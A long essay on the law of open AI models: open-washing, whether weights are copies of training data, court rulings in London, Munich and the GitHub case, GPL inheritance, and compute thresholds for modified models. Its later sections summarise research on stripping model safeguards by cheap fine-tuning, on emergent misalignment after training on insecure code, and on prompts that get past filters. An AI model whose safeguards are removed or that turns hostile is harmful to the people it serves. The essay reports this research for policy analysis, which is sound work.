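Critics call it open-washing when a company advertises a model as open but withholds the parts outsiders would need to examine it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) set out to measure this in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI*. They used public evidence to rate more than 45 text and image generators as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 dimensions. These dimensions covered what the developer had released (such as weights, code and training data), the documentation (including scientific papers and data sheets), and the licence and means of access.

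Many models that developers called open source were open-weight at best. Developers were especially likely to withhold information about the data used in training and fine-tuning, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse saw as a way to avoid scientific and legal scrutiny. BloomZ, from an international research collaboration, ranked near the top for openness, and Meta's Llama models near the bottom. The judgments involve some discretion, and a simple total would give a data sheet the same weight as the data themselves. But the main finding does not depend on the totals, since anyone can check whether a developer has published its training data.

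Some researchers have argued that a law should not classify a model as open on the basis of one feature, such as its licence, because companies would then concentrate their lobbying on that feature. The European Commission's guidelines have since partly addressed this problem by rejecting licences like Llama's for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. But Nobel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta could fix most of the defects in that licence with small wording changes. Meta would then qualify for the exemption without disclosing anything more about how it trained the model.

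In their 2026 article, Nobel and colleagues reject the division of AI into open and closed. Access to source code gave policymakers a convenient test for software, which they used in purchasing rules, competition cases and liability. In AI, different parties control the chips, the data and the weights, and each has its own reasons for sharing or withholding them. Nobel and colleagues also argue that the division encourages extreme proposals. American officials have restricted narrow kinds of open-source software, such as encryption programs, but never came close to banning all of it. By contrast, some proposed licensing schemes for AI would in practice have prevented the open release of the most capable models.

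The article finds the same simplification in American policy. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan describes both "open-source" and "open-weight" models as ones that anyone can download and modify. It encourages the release of both, so a company that publishes only its weights gets as much encouragement as one that also publishes its data. A 2024 report by a Commerce Department agency used the more precise term "widely available model weights" in its title, but Nobel and colleagues criticise it for paying too little attention to the other components. A bipartisan House task force did better that year, describing a continuum in which a developer can open some parts of a model and keep others closed. None of these documents creates a legal exemption, so the confusion has less effect than in the EU.

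### The case for keeping the exemption

Defenders of the EU's exemption can point to what people do with weights alone. Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Llama 3.1 matched a leading closed model at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company. Start-ups and universities can adapt a model they could not afford to train.

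The exemption also saves small developers work. Without it, the Allen Institute, the American non-profit behind Olmo 3, would need a representative in the EU to keep the model's documentation available for ten years. That requirement might lead a non-profit not to release its models in Europe. This argument applies mainly to organisations that train models from scratch, because under a separate rule most people who only fine-tune a model do not count as its provider.

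Another defence is that the test is easy to apply. A developer can read its licence in an afternoon and know roughly whether it qualifies, whereas regulators and developers could argue at length over 14 judgments. The Act could keep most of this simplicity and still fit neural networks better if it excused a developer only from documenting what it had already published. The Allen Institute, which has released its data, code and training logs, would have little left to write. The company with the Apache licence would have to describe its training process and report its test results, but could keep the data secret.

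## Is a model a copy or a derivative work of its training data?

Developers who publish weights want to know whether they own them, and the writers, musicians and programmers whose work went into the training data want to know whether the weights infringe their copyright. Assembling a dataset requires copying a great many works. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a 2026 article by the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training. In June 2025 two California judges excused such copying as fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed uses, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. But if the weights file is itself an infringing copy, its developer infringes again whenever it duplicates the file, and so does everyone who downloads it.

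Copyright owners make two claims about a model. The copy claim is that the weights contain a particular work, such as a novel, in a form from which someone can recover it. The derivative-work claim is that the whole model is an adaptation of everything in its training data, as a film is an adaptation of a novel, even if nobody can recover any of it. An owner needs evidence about each work to prove the copy claim, but would only need to show what the developer trained on to prove the derivative-work claim.

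### Why object code was the easy case

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". Object code easily meets this definition. Anyone with the source code of adder2 can compile it with the same compiler and compare the result byte by byte with a suspect file. If all fifteen bytes match, the file contains the program.

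Nobody can compare a model's weights with a novel in this way. Lemley and Cooper explain that even a model's developers usually cannot point to the weights that hold a particular passage. Finding out whether a model holds the passage requires running it. The model gives every candidate for the next token a probability, and a separate decoding program picks one. Many decoding programs pick partly at random, so the same prompt may produce the passage on one run and not on the next.

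Even a matching output does not prove that a model has memorised a text. The toy network that adds two reproduces both of its training examples, but only because they follow from the rule it has learned. To prove memorisation, one must show that the model gives the text a far higher probability than its general knowledge of the language can explain. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, did this with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1957 example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence. After "Colorless", a Llama model with 70 billion weights gave "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It gave each later word more than 0.9. No rule of English predicts those words, so the model must have retained the sentence.

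### The whole model as a derivative work

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors argued that the Llama models were infringing derivative works because they could not function without the expressive information taken from the authors' books. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed this claim in November 2023 and called it "nonsensical". That year, another California judge rejected a similar claim by artists who had sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion.

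Lemley and Cooper explain that American courts treat a work as derivative only if it is substantially similar to the original in its protected expression, which is also the test for a copy. A film shares the plot, characters and dialogue of its novel. A model's weights share none of these with a novel unless they somehow contain its text, and a copyright owner who can show that they do has already proved that the model is a copy.

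The compilation analogy would give authors whose work was used in training a much better argument. If the data are the source code and the weights are the binary, then the reasoning of *Apple v. Franklin*, which treats both forms as one work, would make every model a copy of every page it was trained on. Franceschelli and his co-authors make a similar argument. They treat the weights as a compressed version of the dataset and conclude that the weights are a reproduction of the data or, more likely, a derivative work. On their view, a developer would also need those authors' permission for what the model generates.

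Compression is an accurate technical description of training, since a program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. But compression can involve very different degrees of loss. A zip file restores a photograph exactly, whereas a single number for its average colour, though also computed from the photograph, restores nothing recognisable. Franceschelli and colleagues accept that training compresses different works with different amounts of loss. This is a good reason to judge each work separately, and it weakens the case for calling the whole model one derivative work.

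Chhabria did not decide the copy claim in *Kadrey*. His June 2025 ruling found Meta's training fair use on the evidence before him, and it mentions memorisation only as a way the model's outputs might harm the market for the books. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the ruling does not analyse weights as copies. In June 2026 the plaintiffs asked Chhabria for permission to appeal the fair-use ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

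According to Lemley and Cooper, the US Copyright Office reasoned in its 2025 report on AI training that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything contained in them is a fixed copy too. They object that the Office cited no case for this. The reasoning does deal with permanence, since a weights file on a disk is as stable as any other file, but a court would still have to decide whether the weights contain a particular work.

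### How much text comes out

Cooper, Lemley and several colleagues gave a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, and the model produced a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. The match was 99.2%, and most of the differences were in formatting or came from the model's American spelling, because the researchers compared its text with the British edition. Their decoding program made no random choices, so the same prompt gave the same book each time. When given the first sentence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the model produced hundreds of pages of that novel nearly word for word.

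The procedure failed completely with *Sandman Slim*, a novel in Llama's training data by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. When prompted with the novel's first few sentences, the model gave the hero's name but generated a different story. Longer and shorter prompts did no better.

For a finer measure, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For *Harry Potter* this was above 95% throughout the text, so the model gave each correct token a probability of about 99.9% on average. For books published after training, such as later volumes of a series, which the model cannot have memorised, the probabilities were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. So a model that reproduces a passage even once in a thousand attempts is not doing so by chance.

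These results do not generalise to every model or work. The researchers found much less memorisation of the same books in Llama 1 and Llama 2. Other estimates of the share of training sequences that a model memorises range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and the method. Developers also cannot easily list the works a model has memorised. Testing roughly 200 of the some 200,000 pirated books in one collection took more than a year of processor time.

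Commercial systems add filters between the model and the user, but these did not prevent extraction. A January 2026 study that Lemley and Cooper cite obtained large amounts of copyrighted text from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without trying to get around their safeguards, and from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with prompts designed to do so. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### London and Munich

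Two European courts ruled on the legal status of model weights in November 2025, a week apart. On 4 November the High Court in London decided the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that Getty had dropped a key part of its case during the trial, admitting it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy".

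According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making its weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an "article" can be intangible, but held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that copying during the making of the model was not enough (Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes the passage). She relied on expert evidence that training does not store the images in the model, which Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) describes as unchallenged. The model was trained on two billion images, and its file, at four gigabytes or less, is too small to hold them.

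On 11 November the Regional Court in Munich decided a case between GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, and OpenAI. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the disputed lyrics in training. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that simple prompts, such as a request for the text of a named song, were enough to produce the lyrics, and that the court thought the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. OpenAI objected that GEMA had not identified any specific data in the model that corresponded to a song, but the court did not require this. According to CMS, another law firm, the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" even though they existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, because the model could still render them recognisably.

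OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining. The court held that this exception covers the copies a developer makes to assemble a dataset, but not works that end up in the model (Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It ordered OpenAI to stop and to disclose information so that GEMA could claim damages.

The GEMA and Getty judgments mostly answered different questions, though The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes them as directly contradictory. GEMA claimed that the weights contained specific lyrics and proved it by extracting them. Getty made no such claim, and the London court had evidence that nothing was stored. Researchers had extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion by 2023, so a claimant could have tried to prove that the model held particular photographs. The judge's reasoning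 that an infringing copy must contain a copy would not have ruled out such a finding.

The London and Munich cases still differ somewhat in concept. According to the expert evidence in London, weights do not "directly store" pixel values, and a single image has little effect on the weights. Both statements, with text in place of pixels, could be true of GPT-4 and the lyrics, but the Munich court would have thought them irrelevant. It asked whether the work could be reproduced from the model, whatever form the model holds it in. That is closer to how courts treat object code, which also looks nothing like the text the programmer wrote.

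Neither ruling is final. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the judge who granted it said that the point could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and for software in general. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and had apparently not ruled by early December. Even if Getty wins, the ruling may affect only the downloadable version of the model. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability brings the weights into Britain only for that version, while the web version runs on servers abroad.

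Getty wants the law to treat a model as an infringing copy because of how Stability made it, whatever the model contains. In software, a binary compiled from someone else's source code without permission is an infringing copy because it carries out the same instructions. A programmer who compiles their own source code with a pirated compiler has infringed the copyright in the compiler, but the resulting binary does not contain the compiler. Getty's rule could make that binary infringing too.

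OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the Munich court again ruled largely in GEMA's favour, this time against the music generator Suno. That case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5", and the ruling is not final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de. The EU's Court of Justice could eventually settle the matter for the whole Union. An adviser to that court suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*), but that suggestion concerns what users receive, not what the weights contain.

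### A test based on effort

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. They compare a stored file with Microsoft Word. A user can get a novel from the file with just the file's name, but can get it from Word only by typing it in. Getting 304 pages from a one-sentence prompt is much more like opening a file. When a text emerges only after thousands of attempts, they think the model holds a set of ingredients and the copy is first made when the model produces the output.

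Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta in *Kadrey*, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Under his test, Llama 3.1 is a copy of *Harry Potter*, so the test does not always favour defendants.

The test's main weakness is that the effort needed to extract a passage depends on the decoding program as well as the weights. Suppose that a model continues a 50-token passage correctly once in a thousand random attempts. If the difficulty is spread evenly, the model gives each correct token a probability of about 87%. A program that samples tokens according to these probabilities will nearly always get at least one wrong, while a program that always picks the most likely token will get all fifty right on the first attempt. The weights are the same, so a court would have to decide which program the test should use. Lemley and Cooper recognise the problem, and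 note that decoding without randomness often recovers passages whose probability is only 0.1%.

The answer can also change as researchers find better extraction methods. A model that seems not to contain a book today may turn out to contain it next year, even though its weights have not changed. Object code does not have this problem, because a file either matches the compiled source or does not.

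Haviv and colleagues rejected extraction as evidence in February 2026. They argued that a recognisable text emerges only with the help of prompts and the researcher's prior knowledge, much as a picture reconstructed from a brain scan comes partly from the reconstruction software. Lemley and Cooper reply that the tested model generates the text without a second system, and that careful experiments rule out the prompt as the source. Their reply is convincing for *Harry Potter*, where the prompt was tiny compared with the output.

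Lemley and Cooper dislike the result of their own test and would prefer a rule based only on infringing outputs, since a copy that nobody sees does little harm. As they read the current statute, a developer that publishes its weights has more legal exposure than one that keeps them on its own servers, because every download makes another copy. They see no policy reason to treat open models more harshly.

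### Two novels in one model

Suppose a company publishes a language model, and a publisher sues over two novels in the training data, each about 100,000 tokens long. The model reproduces nearly all of the first novel when someone types its opening sentence. For the second, the publisher's expert tests 2,000 successive passages of 50 tokens, and the model reproduces twelve of them word for word, each about once in a thousand random attempts. Three of the twelve come from the copyright notice, and two are quotations from the Bible. The other seven total 350 tokens, about a third of one percent of the book.

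| Approach | Novel that comes out nearly whole | Novel that yields scattered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model is a derivative work of its data | Infringing | Infringing |
| London: an infringing copy must contain a copy | Probably a copy, if the publisher claims and proves storage | Probably not a copy of the novel |
| Munich: simple prompts bring out a recognisable work | A copy | A copy of any original passage that simple prompts bring out |
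| Lemley and Cooper: extraction takes little effort | A copy | Not a copy of the novel, but perhaps of a few passages |

The derivative-work approach gives the same answer for both novels, and would do so for a third novel even if the model output none of its text. The other approaches depend on evidence about each book.

The seven passages are the harder part of the case. Copying a small part of a work can infringe if that part contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression. The copyright notice and the Bible quotations do not count, since the novelist did not write them or the law does not protect them. The EU Court of Justice held in 2009 that an eleven-word extract may be protected if it is original enough, so a European court could take the remaining passages seriously. An American court might dismiss them as trivial, especially if extracting one takes a thousand attempts.

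The company could still win on the first novel in the United States. Lemley and Cooper think a court might excuse a copy inside a model as fair use for much the same reasons that courts have excused training, particularly if the model never outputs the text to users. If that defence failed, the publisher could seek damages and destruction of the model. Removing only that book, the usual alternative to destruction, is unreliable in a neural network.

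### Does a model trained on GPL code inherit the GPL?

Models learn to program partly from code under the GPL, a copyleft licence that requires anyone who distributes a work based on that code to license it under the GPL too. If a model counts as a work based on its training data, a developer that trained on GPL code could distribute the model only under the GPL, and releasing the weights under an Apache licence would be a breach.

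The source code of the Linux kernel takes up roughly 1.5 gigabytes and is under the GPL. Suppose a company trains a network with two billion weights on this code alone, until the network recites any file when given its name. The company then sells the weights, a file of about 4 gigabytes, under a closed licence. Customers ask for the files one by one, compile them and run Linux. If a trained model were never a copy or derivative work of its data, the company would have freed Linux from the GPL just by storing it in a different format, and anyone could do the same with any program.

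The argument shows that weights can be a copy. Under both the Munich court's reasoning and Lemley and Cooper's test, this file would be a copy of Linux, because a file name is enough to retrieve each part. But the argument does not show that training on GPL code always passes on the licence. The company's network falls under the GPL because it contains Linux, whereas a general model trained on Linux among trillions of other tokens may contain only a few Linux functions, or none.

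Free software licensing already has a precedent for judging output by its content. Programs built with the GNU compiler do not fall under the GPL merely because the compiler does. But Bison, a GNU tool that writes parsers (programs that analyse the structure of text), copied a sizeable piece of its own code into each parser, so for years people could use those parsers only in free programs, until the project added an exception. Version 3 of the GPL explicitly covers the output of a covered program "only if the output, given its content, constitutes a covered work".

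In these examples the GPL program is the tool, whereas in training the GPL code is the raw material. A compiled binary does fall under the licence of its source code, but that is because it carries out the instructions in the source. Whether weights do anything comparable depends on what they contain.

The GPL's conditions also apply only to acts that need copyright permission. Version 3 defines modifying a work as copying or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". If courts extend the fair-use rulings on books to code, a developer in the United States needs no permission to train on it, and the licence's conditions do not apply to that training. Public code also comes under many licences, some of which conflict, as version 3 of the GPL does with code released under version 2 only. If each licence governed the entire model, nobody, including developers who want to make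 free models, could lawfully distribute a model trained on code under all of them. This is a practical objection to the rule and does not show that it is legally wrong.

A general model that has memorised one substantial GPL module presents a hard practical case. The module's author could claim that anyone who distributes the weights distributes a copy of the module without the required terms. Version 3 of the GPL requires a distributor to license the entire modified work on the same terms, although it exempts separate and independent works that are merely stored alongside GPL code on the same disk. With ordinary software, a company in this position can replace the module in a few weeks and keep the rest of its product closed. In a model, the weights that encode the module also do other things, so they hardly count as separate and independent. The GPL's terms could therefore apply to the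 whole model.

Much memorised code is short and functional, and copyright protects such code weakly or not at all, so a claim over a standard loop would fail even though one over a novel's first chapter might succeed. If a model does infringe the copyright in GPL code, a court can award damages or stop distribution, but it does not put the model under the GPL. The company can then choose between complying with the licence and withdrawing the model.

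### The GitHub case

No American appeals court has ruled on these arguments. The most prominent lawsuit by open-source programmers relied on a different argument and ended, for now, with the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026). The anonymous plaintiffs sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in 2022 over Copilot, a coding assistant. OpenAI and GitHub had trained it on billions of lines of public code, including the plaintiffs'. Much of that code carries open-source licences that require anyone who copies it to include the licence, the author's name and the copyright notice. The plaintiffs alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without any of this information.

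They relied on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information". *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) counts a work's licence as part of this information and reads the section as a way to ensure that users learn the terms of what they copy. The claim is attractive to open-source authors because they need not show that the model is a copy or a derivative work. The statute also sets damages at $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

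The trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the claim after two rounds of amendments. *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) explains that he required the copy without the notice to be identical to the original work. In September 2024 he allowed the plaintiffs to appeal on this point before the rest of the case ended.

On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the programmers had standing to sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but that they had no claim under section 1202. The court reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never contained a notice, rather than removing the notice from copies of existing works. On this reading, someone who copies a file and deletes its header has removed information, but a model that generates the same code one token at a time, without the header, has not.

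The distinction fits the word "remove" well. The phrase "new works" fits less well when the output matches somebody's existing code, because an exact reproduction is another copy of the old work for copyright purposes. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomes the ruling because it keeps a narrow provision from becoming a new source of copyright liability. Mullin was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case.

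The court did not have to decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, whether the weights contain anybody's code, or whether a copyleft licence extends to them, because by the time of the appeal the complaint contained only the section 1202 claim and two claims for breach of contract. It also refused to consider the argument that the companies had removed notices when they prepared the training data, because the plaintiffs had not properly raised it. Other programmers can still bring that claim, which would resemble the ordinary case of deleting a header. The contract claims were not part of the appeal, and they could still lead a court to decide what an open-source licence requires of a company that trains a model on the code.

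## When does a changed model become a new model?

In copyright law, the concept of a derivative work helps courts decide whether someone has reused another author's expression. Since 2024, lawmakers have also used the word "derivative" in AI safety rules, to help decide who must test a changed model and who is responsible for the harm it does.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a vetoed bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, gave "derivative" a different meaning from the one it has in copyright law. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies of a model and copies combined with other software. A copyright lawyer would call an unmodified copy a reproduction, and would not assume that connecting two programs makes one a derivative of the other. The bill included these copies so that the original developer's duties would follow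 the weights.

Comparing two versions of ordinary software's source code usually shows who is responsible for a change, but comparing two weights files does not show whether a harmful answer comes from the later training or from an ability the first developer's training had already produced.

### Five ways to make one model from another

The toy network that adds two, with weights of 1 and 2, illustrates the main cases. An exact copy has the same weights and behaves identically, while a quantised copy has rounded weights and behaves almost identically. A fine-tuned copy starts with the same weights and is trained further, for example until it adds three.

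A merge combines the weights of several models with the same architecture, usually by averaging them. Averaging a network that adds two with a network that adds four gives a network that adds three, but only because the two networks are otherwise alike. If one network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 6, and another multiplies by 6 and then by 1, both multiply by 6 overall, but their average multiplies by 3.5 twice, which is 12.25 overall. Developers therefore mostly merge models that descend from the same base model.

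A distilled model is trained from scratch or from a model other than the one being distilled. For example, its developer runs the old network on 1 and 2, gets 3 and 4, and trains the new network on those answers. The new network learns to add two, although its developer never opened the old network's weights file. With large networks, the weights of the two models would look nothing alike.

### Three tests that count operations

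SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model, with a full set of duties. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, anyone who spent less than $10 million had no obligations. At the processor prices used for Olmo 3, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $55 million, so the $10 million condition would have mattered only once computing became much cheaper.

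The final text contained a drafting error. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning stayed within the compute limit but cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $200 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The supporters' summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which is probably what the drafters meant.

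Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can modify a model into a new one, but the Act does not define when this happens. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data.

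The line applies only to changes made by someone other than the original developer. If the developer makes the changes itself, the Commission treats everything after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The same fine-tune can therefore count as a new model or as part of the original, depending on who does it.

The US AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, exempted published weights from export control and used compute to decide when a model built on them lost the exemption. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary, this happened when the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

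### A hundred million tokens

Suppose a company fine-tunes the model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, about as much text as a thousand novels. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 70 billion × 100 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original training run took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 150,000 times as much. If that run cost nearly $12 million, the fine-tune would cost about $80 at the same rate.

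| Test | Where the line lies | Tokens needed to reach it with 70 billion weights | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | About 71 trillion | The fine-tuner becomes a developer with its own duties |
| EU guidelines (in use) | More than a third of the original compute | About 5 trillion | The modifier becomes a provider, for the modification only |
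| EU fallback (in use) | A third of 10²³ FLOP, for a model without systemic risk | About 80 billion | The same |
| US Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | At least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations | About 60 trillion | A model built on published weights can come under export control |

Neither American test would have applied to a model of this size, because both covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the table shows how much additional training the drafters had in mind. The company in the example would have to repeat its fine-tune 50,000 times, on new text each time, to reach the EU's main threshold.

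The EU's two thresholds are also far apart. Someone who knows the original model's training compute can use 5 trillion tokens, at a cost of about $4 million, before becoming a provider. Someone who can't find or estimate that figure becomes a provider after 80 billion tokens, which cost about $62,000. Developers who qualify for the open-source exemption don't have to document their training compute, so people who build on open models are the most likely to face the lower threshold.

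### What a little training can change

Several experiments suggest that a small amount of training can change a model substantially, whereas a short patch often makes only a small difference to a program. This weakens the case for requiring a lot of further training before a changed model counts as new. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven processor-hours, compared with roughly 980,000 for the main training of the similarly sized Olmo 3. With a simple method for extending its reasoning, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The base model must already have contained most of the mathematical knowledge, and the fine-tuning trained the model to use it.

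Safety behaviour can change as easily. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues weakened the safeguards of 15 open-weight models by training each on a single prompt, with little loss of general ability. Qian and colleagues (2026) found that light further training could restore knowledge that a developer had tried to remove through unlearning.

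These results are a problem for any rule that measures a change by the compute it used, though they do not show that every small fine-tune matters. A theatre that teaches a model Sondheim's style uses about as much compute as someone who removes the model's safeguards, but only removing the safeguards produces a model that would concern a regulator.

### Whose fault is a fine-tune?

The best-known complaint about SB 1047 was that it made developers responsible for what other people did to their models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the standard way of fine-tuning language models, made this complaint forcefully in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). He was writing in June 2024, when the bill's sponsor proposed releasing the original developer from liability if someone else fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of the compute originally used to train it.

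Howard's example was Qwen 2, an Alibaba model whose answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang followed the Chinese government's position. Another developer fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time to make Dolphin, which called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status and described the detention of Uyghurs. Under a 25% rule, Alibaba would have been responsible for Dolphin's behaviour, although it had trained its own model to do the opposite. Howard proposed that the law should regulate deployed systems, because a model's weights do nothing until someone runs them in a system. This would put the duty on whoever is best placed to test the finished product. It would do less about a person who downloads dangerous weights and doesn't intend to obey the law.

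The complaint was partly right about the early drafts. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defends the bill against much of the criticism, concedes that under the 16 May text a developer could alter someone else's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it.

The legislature then amended the bill. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for a group that supported the bill, explains the last round of changes. Fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million would make the fine-tuner a developer, and no agency could lower that figure. The original developer would be responsible only for harm that its own model caused or "materially enabled". If a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model without the developer's weights, the developer would not be responsible. The final text also excluded harm from information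 that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The state could seek civil penalties from developers only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The duty to be able to shut a model down went through a similar correction. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that this "kill switch" would end open-source AI, because nobody can switch off a file on someone else's computer. Amendments in June had limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, but another clause still read "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings thinks this inconsistency may explain the confusion. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only training and the models and derivatives they controlled. The objection that published weights cannot be recalled was therefore sound against the earlier wording, but it no longer applied to the shutdown duty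 when the bill reached the governor.

Part of the original complaint still applied after the amendments. Before releasing a covered model, its developer had to take reasonable care to stop the model's derivatives from causing critical harm, and its tests had to account for later modification. Brookings reports that a determined person can remove the safeguards of leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer whose model could help with a biological weapon without its safeguards might have no lawful way to publish the weights.

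That consequence is easier to defend than the one Howard described. Stripping a model's safeguards exposes abilities that the developer's own training produced, and the developer can test for them before release by removing the safeguards itself. Dolphin's opinions about Taiwan are a poor example, because the final bill covered only harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. A fine-tune that adds a dangerous skill the base model lacked is a harder case. The developer might still have "materially enabled" the harm by providing a good starting point, and the bill left courts to decide how much help was material.

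In his message vetoing California's SB 1047, Newsom (2024) objected that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered where and for what purpose people use a system. His criticism applies to compute tests in general, including tests of when a modified model is new.

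### Why regulators count operations anyway

Compute has practical advantages as a measure. A company can use the number of weights and tokens to work out how many operations a fine-tune will take before it starts. It can then find out which rules apply without testing the model, so the answer does not depend on a choice of test questions.

The EU's relative line also treats large and small models alike. Training on a billion tokens takes ten times as much compute for a model with 70 billion weights as for one with seven billion, so a fixed line could apply to someone who modifies a large model but not to someone who makes essentially the same change to a small one. SB 1047's fixed line had this defect, because it equaled 30% of the training compute of a model that had just reached 10²⁶ operations but 3% for a model trained with ten times as much.

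A high threshold also spares small developers. The Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so most people can build on existing models without new paperwork. According to Pinsent Masons's article on the draft guidelines, the EU's AI Office assumed that no modification then in use would make anyone the provider of a model with systemic risk, and called the threshold "forward-looking".

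Critics think the line will remain in the wrong place. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that it may suit some fine-tuning but miss other changes that alter a model's behaviour and risks without much computing. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that improvements in distillation and small specialised models raise the same problem for the Act's compute thresholds in general. The thresholds can also catch too many models. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

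Merging shows that the compute used to change a model can reveal little about the change. Averaging two models with 70 billion weights each takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, one addition and one halving for each pair of weights. For a model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the EU's one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The Commission's guidelines partly allow for this by requiring providers to include the compute that went into the combined weights when they estimate whether a model poses a systemic risk. But if both models came from the same base, the wording does not make clear whether to count the base once or twice. If the base took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting it twice would put the merged model over the 10²⁵ threshold.

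### Measuring the change itself

An alternative is to compare what the two models can do. An early version of SB 1047 compared capabilities to decide which models to cover. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the bill included any model about as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations would have been in 2024. The legislature dropped that clause and relied on compute and cost alone.

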